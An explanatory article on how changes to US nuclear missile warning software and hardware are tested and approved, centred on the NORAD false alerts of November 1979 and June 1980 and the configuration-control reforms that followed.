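# How changes to nuclear warning software and learned detectors are tested and approved

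## What a nuclear warning system is and what configuration control does

A nuclear attack warning system is the network of sensors, computers, communication links and command posts that a state uses to detect missile launches and judge whether they threaten it. Its operators have little time, because an intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to reach its target and one launched from a submarine can take less. A false alarm, meaning a report of an attack or launch that did not happen, could lead a government to prepare for war. If the system fails to report a real launch, which is called a missed detection, the country's leaders could be left unwarned and its bombers on the ground.

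After a warning system enters service, programmers patch its software, engineers replace old computers, and analysts adjust the detection threshold, the signal strength or score above which the system reports a detection. Configuration control is the set of rules under which people propose, review, test, approve, record and, if necessary, undo every such change. Makers of cars and medicines use it too. In American attack warning, much of its history follows from an incident on 9 November 1979, when test data reached the live displays of the North American air defence command, NORAD. A detector built by machine learning takes its decision rule from data, and how to approve it again after each retraining is still an open question.

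### From the sensor to the command post

The warning chain is easiest to follow as it was in 1980. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate that summer's false alerts. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) divided the system into sensors, computer centres with their links, and command posts.

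If the Soviet Union had launched an intercontinental missile that year, an infrared satellite would have detected the heat of its motor shortly after launch, and the system would have compared this infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Several minutes later, the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) would have tracked the missile itself, and another radar would have detected it near the end of its flight. If a submarine had launched the missile off the east or west coast, the coastal Pave Paws radars would have been the next to detect it after the satellites.

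The data went to four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska (which ran the bombers and the land-based missiles), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws fed all four directly. NORAD also computed its own assessment and sent it to the other three, so duty officers there could compare two separate computations for a submarine-launched attack. BMEWS and the remaining sensors fed NORAD alone. An officer at Strategic Air Command could therefore check NORAD's report of an intercontinental attack against satellite data, but received no data directly from BMEWS.

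The later system has the same basic structure but more parts. In the late 1990s, according to NSSA's *Command and Control (C2) and Data Handling*, radars and infrared satellites sent individual and summary messages to missile warning centres at Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's underground site. The best public source for later years is an instruction that US Strategic Command issued in September 2011 and released with redactions in 2018. Hayes (2026) goes through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and warns that newer rules and equipment may have replaced parts of it.

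In that account, a control station in Colorado combines data from the infrared satellites into event reports. Each report then travels by two parallel routes, a fast one that would not survive an attack and a slower one that might. A communications processor at the receiving centre discards whichever copy arrives second. In its research budget for fiscal year 2021, the U.S. Air Force called the layer that carries and processes data between sensors and users a "system of systems", which suggests that changing one part could affect others.

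Strategic Command split the work of warning into detection (picking out a launch from background noise such as aurora or solar glare), discrimination (working out whether the launch threatens anyone the United States protects) and notification (getting the result to the command centres). A change to the system can harm any of the three.

### Dual phenomenology

Dual phenomenology means checking a warning with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, such as one that detects heat from a missile's motor and a radar that detects an echo from its body. Few things other than a missile produce both signals in the right place and order. Hart and Goldwater wrote that dual phenomenology had been a critical feature of the design for many years before 1980 and was most useful when data were ambiguous. A second kind of sensor is still needed. *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), Space Operations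 Command's directive for the units that run the sensors, states that satellite outputs cannot "by themselves" provide unambiguous strategic warning.

Strategic Command also applied the principle to how it measured warning coverage. Hayes reports that the 2011 instruction based the coverage rating on separate ratings of the infrared and radar systems. A system is rated green if it covers at least 75 per cent of a defined threat area, yellow if it covers 25 to 74.9 per cent, and red if it covers less.

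Two sensors that rely on different physics stop being independent once the same computer processes their data. If that computer reports a false launch or drops a real one, having both sensors helps only if someone downstream can still check the raw sensor reports. In 1980, the command posts could do this for some sensors but not for others.

### The three conferences

People, not computers, decided what a warning meant, in formal telephone conferences among the command posts. The first and lowest level was the missile display conference, in which duty officers evaluated the sensor data. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat to North America. If he saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and directed early steps to help forces survive. A missile attack conference would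 have brought in the President.

Hart and Goldwater gave these counts:

| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Most routine conferences presumably dealt with natural heat sources and harmless launches. The command posts also held them when staff changed a sensor's position or configuration in a way that might produce odd readings. Evaluating the side effects of such changes was thus part of daily work, though the senators gave no separate figure for these conferences.

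The threat assessment conferences are more informative, although there were only four. Two were prompted by real objects: a rocket body about to fall out of orbit, and a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles, one of which produced an unusual projected danger area. The other two were prompted by problems inside the warning system, the test data of November 1979 and a failed chip in June 1980, although the sensors had detected nothing.

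By 2011 the names had changed, and Strategic Command's instruction refers to National Event and National Threat conferences. Hayes notes that no current public data show how many events the system detects and dismisses each day.

### What can change

Software is the obvious thing to control, but many other things can change what appears on a commander's display. Several examples come from the repairs made after June 1980.

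- Code. NORAD added a cyclic redundancy check, a calculation that exposes corruption of a message on its way between computers.
- Thresholds and other settings. An engineer can often change these without touching the program.
- Reference data on missile signatures. A new missile type may call for a new entry, and a wrong entry can make a real launch look like something else.
- Message formats. NORAD gave the message with which it constantly tests its lines a new format, distinct from that of an attack message.
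- Hardware, down to single circuit boards. The 1980 plans included new message processors and a bypass for a routing device that was twenty years old.
- Sensor positions, which decide what a satellite or radar can detect and at what angle.
- Operating procedures. Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. It now told him, under most conditions, to compare direct sensor data with NORAD's data.
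- In a learned detector, the model and its training data. New data can yield a new decision rule while every line of surrounding code stays the same.

### The steps of configuration control

The clearest public description of the steps is in a civilian document, NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2019). NIST is the US standards agency, and its guide covers federal computer systems other than national security systems, though officials may adopt it for those too. The Department of Defense (2020) has its own handbook of guidance and best practice. AFACPO's *Change Control*, apparently written for an Air Force acquisition office, draws on both documents. Warning systems have had their own boards. Hayes found that the 2011 instruction relied on Operations Review Boards and Configuration Control Boards for strict control of procedures and architecture.

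Configuration control starts from a baseline, the approved and recorded state of a system's hardware, software, settings and data. The baseline is needed to identify what a change has altered. A change request states what somebody wants to alter and why, and may come from a user, a manager or a supplier's patch. NIST allows an organisation to exempt some kinds of change or approve them in advance. The rest go to impact analysis, in which specialists work out what else the change might affect. Testing then checks their predictions and may reveal effects they missed. It normally includes a regression test, which reruns earlier test cases to find out whether something that worked has stopped working.

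The approval board considers the results. For systems where failure would do great harm, NIST suggests that the board have at least three members. At least one authorised person who is independent of the requester should vet the change, and a supplier may advise but does not vote. Approved changes are then installed under access rules that let only authorised people alter the system. Without those rules, anyone with a password could make changes without the board's approval.

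An audit compares the installed system with the approved record. In 1980 the Air Force Communications Command audited more than 400 NORAD circuits, with over 3,000 wires, and corrected errors in both the wiring and the documents. The general federal control on changes, which CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces, requires agencies to keep records of changes for a set period. Rollback is the return to an earlier baseline when a change goes badly. It requires a complete copy of that baseline, and NIST suggests keeping master copies of approved versions in a protected library.

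### One small change, as an illustration

The following example, including its numbers, is invented. It involves a processor of the kind described above, which receives each report twice and discards the second copy.

The baseline is release 7.3. Each report carries a serial number from 00 to 99, and the program discards any report whose serial number matches one that arrived from the same sensor in the previous ten seconds. On two nights the slow copy of a report arrives fourteen seconds late, so the program keeps it and the display shows two launches instead of one. A maintainer files a change request to lengthen the window from ten seconds to twenty.

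The analyst who studies the impact of changing this one number asks how quickly serial numbers can repeat. The sensor can send eight reports a second, so in a mass attack it would use all hundred numbers in 12.5 seconds and start again. This does no harm with a ten-second window. With a twenty-second window, the program would treat new reports as late copies and discard them, so real launches would disappear from the display during the kind of attack the system exists to detect. The maintainer revises the request so that the program also compares observation times, which match only when the reports are copies.

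Testers load the new version, 7.4, on separate equipment. They rerun the old cases, then simulate late copies and a raid at the full rate, and check whether every simulated launch appears exactly once. The board, which includes an operator and an engineer who did not work on the change, approves 7.4 on condition that it goes on the standby computer first. Technicians install it there, watch it for a week, and then update the main computer.

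An auditor later compares both machines with the record. The standby has the new program but the old ten-second setting, because the setting is in a separate file that the installer did not copy. If the main computer had failed, the double launches would have come back. A technician corrects the file.

A month later, version 7.4 falls behind during a heavy exercise because the extra comparison takes time. The crew rolls back to 7.3, restoring both the old program and its settings file. Reports arrive promptly again, but the original fault returns. The board warns the operators that the system may occasionally report a double launch, and it reopens the request.

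### Risk on both sides

The existing system is often unsafe, as the people who run it know, so "when in doubt, do not change it" is often a poor rule. An unrepaired fault can cause a false alarm or a missed detection, just as a bad repair can. Another drawback of delay is that no one person has to sign for it.

No setting eliminates both missed launches and false alarms. Hart and Goldwater called it "a continuing problem" to keep the satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch without swamping the system with irrelevant data. According to Hayes, Strategic Command's instruction describes the rate of anomalous reports as adjustable but impossible to reduce to zero. The instruction also sets the balance differently for different users. Commanders in a theatre of war, where short-range missiles are minutes away, accept more false reports in return for faster warning, while warning of an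 attack on North America has to be unambiguous. The two warning services share some satellites and ground stations, so a misconfiguration in one can affect the other.

Under the instruction's procedures for theatre warning, a released report of a launch that never took place is a "false report", and the crew must cancel it at once. If a real launch meets the reporting criteria and no operator releases a report of it, that is a "mission failure". If a system fault keeps producing false reports, the crew may switch off dissemination until someone corrects the fault, but the site would not report any real launch during that time.

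NORAD's 1980 list of improvements included a bypass for a digital television system that the engineers already called unreliable. Officials had approved the bypass, which was due for completion in March 1981, but it still had no funding when the senators reported in October 1980.

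## The November 1979 test data incident

On 9 November 1979, the displays in NORAD's underground command post showed a mass Soviet missile attack on North America. Staff had been testing software for 427M, NORAD's main computer system, by running a simulated attack through it, and the simulated missiles appeared on the screens duty officers used to watch for real ones. NORAD's computers automatically sent the same warning to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon.

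The 427M attack warning system was in use before it was finished, which made it hard to avoid the bad practice of testing unfinished software on a working system. Hart and Goldwater wrote that it came on line in 1979, eleven years after its conception. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, 427M had 84 computers and more than ten million program instructions, and its initial operational capability, a formal milestone, had slipped from 1976 to November 1981.

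NORAD officers told Senator Hart in December 1979 that, before the incident, they had recommended an additional computer so that tests could be run in isolation, but the request had failed for lack of funds. A summary of that briefing appears in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University.

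### The first six minutes

Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the incident to President Carter in a top secret memorandum. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, handled the memorandum at the White House. Odom remarked in his covering note (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979) that Brown added very little to what Brzezinski had already told the President, but Brown's memorandum is the most detailed official account from the time.

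Brown wrote that the crew at NORAD could not immediately tell the display from a real attack and rightly began the procedures for a mass raid. An officer at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within sixty seconds, officers there and at Strategic Air Command had noticed that something was wrong, and inconsistencies began to emerge at NORAD after about a minute. The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. The radars that should have been tracking them were working normally but had detected none, and the infrared satellites were also working and had detected no matching launches. The officers judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm and therefore saw no need for a missile attack conference.

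According to a later edition from the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 ballistic missiles, and eight minutes passed before NORAD reached its conclusion. The missile counts are compatible, since Brown's figure covers only submarine-launched missiles. The two times may refer to different moments, such as the judgement in the conference and NORAD's formal assessment.

The false warning was convincing partly because several command posts received it. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that this kept it from looking like a local glitch. But the agreement between the screens was very weak evidence of an attack, because they all took the warning from NORAD's computers. Direct data from the satellites and coastal radars showed that the warning was false. It also helped that the test scenario included so many submarine missiles,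 because the command posts had their own radar data for that kind of missile.

NORAD launched ten fighters, according to the National Security Archive, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which the President would direct a nuclear war, took off without him. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force, but other accounts contradict him. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says bomber and missile forces went on full alert.

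Brown's version is probably more accurate. He had reason to play down the incident, but he was writing in secret to a President who could check his account, and he admitted that the fighters and the command aircraft had taken off. Bomber crews did start their engines during the false alerts of June 1980, so later writers may have merged the incidents.

Defence officials gave the public a milder account, saying that the alert had not been urgent enough to warrant notifying top officials, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of a press report from the time. On 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially concerned that American leaders had reportedly not known of it at the time.

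### The 3 a.m. telephone call

The best-known story about the incident may be about a different night. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member who later ran the CIA, told it in his 1996 memoir, which the National Security Archive quotes. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone the President, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates wrote that someone had loaded military exercise tapes into the computer.

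The Archive's 2012 edition placed the call on 9 November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, when a failed chip caused another false alert, and several details support his date. Hart and Goldwater put the first false display that night at 2:26 a.m. Washington time. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written three days later, also places a missile threat conference call early that morning. The Archive's later edition quotes Odom's comment on that conference, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". The number 2,200 also fits, since the faulty chip put twos where there should have been zeros.

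The figure of 250 does not fit the chip failure, and the exercise tapes suggest November. UPI (2019) puts the November alarm at 3 a.m., which would fit Gates's story but may have been taken from it. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a real call that Odom received from the Pentagon at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, a month before the test data incident, about a single missile off Oregon. In his memorandum that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) wrote that the duty officers had considered calling a conference that would have included Brzezinski. Gates's memoir, written more than sixteen years later, could easily have combined details from these nights. The call in his story more likely came in June 1980, and Brown's account of November does not depend on it.

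### How the test data got out

Newspapers reported, based on Pentagon briefings, that a NORAD staff member had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. According to the Archive, which draws on research by the political scientist Scott Sagan, the simulated attack was part of software being tested on the 427M computers and was "inexplicably transferred" to the regular warning display. A tape may still have been involved, because the State Department told NATO allies that the system had mistakenly transmitted part of a test tape and that no operator had made an error. The press version has persisted, and UPI was still referring to a launch drill in 2019.

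Brown called the incident the inadvertent introduction of a test scenario and treated it largely as a failure of procedure. Within two weeks, in a memorandum that Odom forwarded, Brown told Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated". He described a ban on connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and a warning to everyone concerned.

A later Air Force article, Smith's *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, gives a simpler explanation. Smith writes that the testers had planned to use an offline backup system but ran the scenario on the operational one instead. That would explain how the data reached the displays, but the article is a weak source for 1979. It also says that the command centres notified the President, the United States began to posture its nuclear forces, and the Soviet Union detected this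 and responded in kind. The first two claims conflict with Brown's memorandum. On the third, the Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence detected anything before the American press reports.

The investigators were the least certain about the cause. NORAD set up an Operations Review Board, similar in function to an aircraft accident board, which spent four months testing and analysing the failure. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, sent its report to the Air Force Chief of Staff on 14 March 1980. In his covering letter, Hartinger (1980) wrote that the failure lay in the Message Generator Recorder, apparently the equipment that supplied the simulated messages, and that the board had been unable to replicate exactly how it failed. The board's last attempt was on 14 February. Hartinger left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

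The board was still trying to find out why the data crossed when Brown said it could not happen again. If somebody had connected two machines without telling anyone, a rule about connections would be a sensible remedy. But if the equipment was faulty, the data could cross again even if people followed the rule perfectly.

### Two more leaks in March 1980

Test data entered the live system twice more within four months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) contains two accounts, one drafted by the Joint Staff and one by William Perry, the Under Secretary of Defense for research and engineering.

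On 5 March technicians were running simulations at the new Pave Paws radar site on the west coast, which was officially not yet in service but evidently had a live line to the warning system. After two simulations went well, they started another tape at 19:44 Greenwich time. The site's computer treated one of the simulated targets as real and sent it to NORAD, which convened a missile display conference at 19:45.

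The test on 6 March was larger and linked the infrared satellites' ground station in Australia with NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. At 19:00, staff at a data distribution centre told the Australian station to throw a switch. The switch was set to the wrong position, so the station sent out test data as real data. NORAD called a missile display conference at 19:04.

The accounts differ on whose mistake it was. The Joint Staff wrote that the operator in Australia had put the switch in the wrong position, whereas Perry wrote that an operator at Buckley, the American end, had given the wrong order. Clearer labels on the switch would not prevent the second kind of mistake. A covering note for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs nevertheless advised him that the staff draft was "poorly written" and added nothing to Perry's report.

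No forces reacted on either day. For the 6 March test, the organisers had informed every participant 72 hours ahead, lit override lights in NORAD's command centre to show that a test was in progress, and opened a voice line to all the users. A NORAD general monitored the test, as another general officer had the day before. The false data still entered the live system, but people recognised it at once because these precautions had prepared them.

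Perry reported to Brown on 7 March that the established test procedures "preclude any false alert". A false report of an attack had appeared in the warning system on each of the two previous days, so his claim is defensible only if "alert" means forces preparing for war, which none had done. Perry promised corrections to the software and procedures and immediately sent an assistant secretary, Gerald Dinneen, to NORAD to recommend further measures. A week later Hartinger told the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the November incident.

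Perry did not mention that the March precautions protect against test data that escape while everyone knows a test is on, but would do much less about data that escape an hour after the test ends. The precautions could also have led a duty officer to mistake the first signs of a real launch for part of the simulation during the 6 March test, which was scheduled to last six hours.

### The off-site test facility

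NORAD now got the separate computers it had been denied. The facility in Colorado Springs was electrically and physically separate from Cheyenne Mountain, so staff could develop and test changes there with no circuit that could carry simulated missile data to the live displays. Hart and Goldwater reported that officials approved the requirement and the purchase in less than two months, which normally took twelve to eighteen months. The facility began limited operation on 29 September 1980, and NORAD expected it to be fully operational the following March.

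It cost $16 million, according to GAO, and was functionally equivalent to 427M, with computers leased from Honeywell and some equipment bought from Ford Aerospace. The 427M programme was by then $80 million to $100 million over budget, so lack of funds seems a poor reason for refusing an isolated computer before the accident, though the earlier proposal may have been for something smaller.

The advantage of physical separation over the earlier rule about connections is that nobody needs to know exactly how the Message Generator Recorder failed. A machine with no connection to the live system cannot put missiles on that system's displays, whatever the fault. The facility also let programmers deliberately overload new software to find out when it broke, which they could hardly do on the system that was watching for an attack.

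GAO's auditors concluded in May 1981 that "this type of false alert should not recur". They based this on the facility's design, because it was too new to have much of a record. The conclusion is sound for tests that move to the facility, including the kind of software testing that went wrong in November 1979. But a second set of computers in Colorado Springs would not have stopped either of the March 1980 leaks, because one came from a radar site and the other from a satellite ground station, during tests that needed the real equipment.

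Testing in a separate facility has other gaps. A functional equivalent is a different machine, so tests on it are informative only while staff keep it matched to the original. New software must eventually run in Cheyenne Mountain, and the tests may have missed something or the installers may make a mistake. Tests in a separate facility also cannot reveal that a part in the live equipment is wearing out. The chip that caused the false alerts of June 1980 was in the live equipment, and the second alert came while NORAD was deliberately running the live system to reproduce the first.

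### The Test Control Flight

Smith writes that within months of the November incident the Air Force established the Test Control Integration Directorate, later renamed the Test Control Flight, to handle tests that need the live system. The unit reconfigures the operational warning systems so that radars and command centres in different parts of the world can take part in a test without anyone mistaking test data for real data. It does not test hardware or software itself.

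At the time of Smith's article, the flight had 18 members and set up about 150 test and exercise configurations a year, including a handful for national exercises involving the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At least six members worked on each. They kept all the participants on one voice conference throughout, much as the organisers had on 6 March 1980. The main improvement since then is that a permanent staff does this work every few days, instead of each test team making its own arrangements.

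Smith reports that no "anomalous incident" has occurred since 1980 in any test or exercise that the flight has overseen. The evidence for this is thin, though it may well be true. Smith is a public affairs writer for the flight's parent wing who interviewed the unit's director. Smith does not define an anomalous incident, and the claim excludes any test that the flight did not oversee. The starting date is also vague. The March leaks and the false alert of 6 June both happened in 1980, and GAO described the alert as occurring "during operational testing". Smith gives no month for the unit's founding, so these events may have happened before it, or in tests run by someone else.

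A perfect record would also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the flight had run 150 tests a year for thirty years, 4,500 in all, without a leak. When an event has never occurred in a long run of similar, independent trials, statisticians commonly take three divided by the number of trials as the upper limit on its probability, with 95 per cent confidence. For 4,500 tests, that limit is one leak in 1,500 tests, or one every ten years at the flight's pace. The true rate could be far lower, but the record alone could not establish that.

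Outside evidence helps only a little in checking the flight's claim. In 1980 Teledyne Brown Engineering, a contractor auditing NORAD's software, made a preliminary finding that the test control and safety procedures "appear excellent". Five years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that false events "have not stopped" despite NORAD's repairs. It did not attribute these events to tests, so the finding does not contradict the claim. Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had kept records of false data from computers and communications equipment before June 1980, so a comparison with earlier years is impossible. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that there were two or three cases a year.

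The flight's work also carries a risk of missed detection, which Smith does not discuss. Staff who configure a system for a test must restore its normal settings afterwards. On 6 March 1980 a wrongly set switch sent test data as real, and the same kind of mistake at the end of a test could leave a station sending real data as test data. The displays would then show no warning, and there would be no false alarm to investigate. The voice conference lets staff confirm with every site that its settings are back to normal before the call ends.

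## The June 1980 false alerts and the patch that failed

Between 28 May and 6 June 1980, NORAD three times sent false reports of Soviet missiles to other command posts. A circuit had failed in a device that prepared messages for transmission, and because of how the messages were designed, the failure produced reports of an attack. After the second alert, NORAD changed its software to catch the error if it happened again, but the change did not stop a third false report three days later.

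### How zeros became missiles

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending a filler message. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the numbers of missiles. As long as zeros arrived, the receiving post knew the line was open.

Before a message left NORAD, a communications multiplexer formatted it for transmission. The multiplexer contained a minicomputer, and a circuit board connected its output to the line. In testimony recorded in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems* (1981), Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, quoted an official press release that located the fault in this board. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, identified the faulty part as a 74175 integrated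 circuit and noted that the system used none of the standard error detection methods for these messages.

The failing circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s, in random fields and on random lines. In the usual binary codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ by one bit, so a small fault could produce most of the false numbers. That fault could not produce the counts of 9,000 and 6 in the table below. Borning wrote of random digits, which would explain both counts, but Defense Secretary Brown blamed random 2s and listed both numbers without comment.

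NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed a false missile. NORAD also could not see what it was sending to anyone else. When Strategic Air Command telephoned to ask about incoming missiles, the staff at NORAD saw none on their display.

### Three alerts in ten days

Brown reported the incidents to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The table combines his missile counts with the notes on clear displays from Budura's NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

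| Date | Strategic Air Command | Pentagon | Alternate centre | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | none | 9,000 | none |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, then apparently 220 | none | none |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | none |

The false report of 28 May lasted six seconds, and nobody alerted any forces. NORAD began a technical investigation.

On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's duty controller sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft within two minutes and had them start their engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down. Six minutes after the first false report, the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles. The next false report was of 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

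Hart and Goldwater learned from Air Force staff that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the displays followed no logical sequence, and the posts were receiving different numbers. The Pentagon duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling it also triggered routine steps to protect the forces, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false report.

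On the afternoon of 6 June, the crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and the duty officers closed their missile display conference within minutes. Budura recorded false indications for another ten minutes. Strategic Air Command ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false indication.

### The patch

After 3 June, NORAD made a change that Budura calls a "software trap" and Brown, in a memorandum, called an "automatic interrupt". Brown described its purpose both as recognising a repeat of the error and as preventing the transmission of false data. On 6 June it did neither in time, although a White House memorandum that day described the data as "almost identical" to those of 3 June.

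Brown did not explain why the patch failed. One likely reason is that it checked messages inside the computer, where they still contained zeros, before they were corrupted on the board leading to the line. It is unclear how much NORAD knew about the location of the fault when it wrote the patch. Brown told Carter that a Pentagon team had verified the source of the technical problems on 5 June, but Hart and Goldwater wrote that NORAD was still trying to isolate the faulty equipment on 6 June. The team may have traced the fault to the multiplexer but not to the board.

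The patch would also have been hard to test because nobody could make the fault appear on demand. Programmers could have tested the trap with a corrupted message, but only with the kind of corruption they expected, at the point where they expected it. A regression test would have checked that ordinary messages still got through, so a trap that did nothing would have passed.

Instead of relying on a patch, officials could have changed Strategic Air Command's standing instruction to alert the bombers, so that crews stayed in their barracks whatever the multiplexer sent. The Pentagon team reviewed the command's response on 5 June, but the instruction was evidently still in force the next day. There was a serious argument for keeping it. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) pointed out to Carter that nuclear-armed bombers had once stayed in the air but now waited on the ground. He thought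 the bomber force therefore had to raise its alert on any missile warning, however unlikely.

### Reproducing the fault on the live system

NORAD put its computers back in the configuration they had been in on the night of 3 June, hoping the error would recur so that technicians could trace it. This is a sensible way to find an intermittent fault, which otherwise leaves little to examine. But the suspect equipment was still connected to the other command posts, and one of them had orders to act on whatever it received.

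NORAD had a standby computer, the Mission Essential Backup Unit, with completely different hardware and software. It switched to this unit after the second alert, on 6 June, and used it for five months, even though the unit lacked some of the displays NORAD used for detailed attack assessment. If NORAD had switched on 3 June, technicians could have connected the suspect equipment to a recorder instead of a live command post, although disconnecting the lines might have removed whatever made the fault appear.

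The lines may have stayed connected because the error was visible only at the receiving end. NORAD later installed a monitor on the outgoing line, which would have solved that problem. The command posts also opened permanent voice circuits after 6 June to identify false displays quickly. An open voice line, like the one in the March satellite test, would have suited this experiment too, but it might not have been enough. A duty officer who knew about the experiment still could not assume that any missiles on the screen were part of it.

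Brown told Carter that the patch had failed but did not tell him that NORAD had deliberately recreated the faulty configuration. Hart and Goldwater described this experiment without criticising it.

### Removing a cause or exposing an error

Replacing the chip removed only the suspected fault. The Pentagon acknowledged that another hardware failure could still cause an undetected error and promised better error detection.

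The new line-check format removed a more important cause. NORAD's filler message now reported only the state of the communications system and had no fields for missile counts, so a stray 2 in it could not be read as two missiles. But the old format had constantly exercised the fields that a real warning would use, so a fault in them was likely to show up in peacetime. With the new format, such a fault could stay hidden until NORAD had an attack to report.

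The cyclic redundancy check detects errors but does not prevent them. The sender treats the message as a binary number, divides it by an agreed number and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the result is wrong. When bits are subtracted in this division, two equal bits give 0 and two different bits give 1.

Suppose the message is 1000, where the first bit marks the start and the other three give the number of missiles, zero. The agreed divisor is 1011. The sender adds three zeros to make room for the remainder and divides:

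```
1000000
1011000
-------
0011000
0010110
-------
0001110
0001011
-------
0000101
```

The remainder is 101, so the sender transmits 1000101. If a fault changes one bit in transit, turning the count from 000 to 010, the receiver gets 1010101, a report of two missiles. An intact message would leave a remainder of 000, but this one leaves 110, so the receiver discards it. Practical systems use longer checks.

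A check of this kind works only if the sender calculates it before the message reaches the faulty part, because a remainder calculated afterward will match the corrupted message. It also would not have caught the false alert of November 1979, when the computers correctly transmitted warnings of an attack that did not exist.

NORAD added programs that traced each message through its preparation and compared the output with the input. A new display in its command post showed what the other posts were receiving, and monitors on the critical lines sounded an alarm whenever an active missile warning went out. These measures only revealed errors, but GAO reported that NORAD's commander also had to approve every warning before it went out, which could stop a false one but might delay a real one.

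The changed instruction at Strategic Air Command reduced the harm an error could do without changing the computers. According to Budura, the command would no longer alert its forces until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in a warning or direct sensor data supported it. Within weeks, officials had given up a practice that Brown had called a necessary consequence of keeping bombers on the ground. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) describes a message on 12 June clarifying the new procedures to the commands and a conference call the next day to make sure they had understood it.

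Brown approved the main system's return to normal operation on 6 November, after a team of industry experts had unanimously endorsed the repairs. The following May, a little over six months later, DeLauer testified that it had since worked "without flaw". If the system had previously sent false data two or three times a year at random, as NORAD guessed, it would have had a one-in-five to one-in-three chance of going that long without sending any, even if the repairs had achieved nothing.

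### The audits of 427M

The appendix to the Senate report lists checks on the whole 427M system. The Air Force Communications Command audited the wiring and found errors, which meant that the installed system had not matched its baseline. The senators did not say how many errors there were, so it is impossible to tell how bad the mismatch was. Honeywell separately checked the configuration of all its own equipment.

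Teledyne Brown Engineering's preliminary findings on the software were favourable. It reported that NORAD controlled "octal patches" very tightly and kept them to an absolute minimum. These patches change a program's machine instructions directly, without rebuilding it from source. It also found that new versions were small enough to manage, and that staff could trace requirements to test plans, procedures and reports within each major segment of the system. But controlling changes well could not have caught the filler message, because its format was part of the design, and an auditor comparing the system with its specification would have found nothing wrong.

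The audits also left some doubt about whether the chip caused the alerts. Four laboratories and companies studied tarnish on its pins and ruled out the tarnish as a cause. One of them, Ford Aerospace, worked with NORAD's engineers and concluded that the chip itself was at fault. Ford Aerospace had a stake in that finding because it had helped to write the software for the communications segment. Other engineers repaired five-volt and twelve-volt power supplies in that segment. Chips in the 74175's family run on five volts and can malfunction if the supply is unsteady, although the senators did not connect these repairs with the alerts.

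Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, according to the National Security Archive. The Pentagon's outside experts thought there was a "high probability" that the circuit was the source of the false alerts. DeLauer later testified without qualification that the cause was "a failure of a chip".

### People, chips and organisations

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people recognised the false data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. Scott Sagan thought such confidence was misplaced, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument. He thought that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting organisational failings, and that the false warnings came from deeper faults in the design of the command system. He also thought the outcome could have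 been worse if the alerts had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

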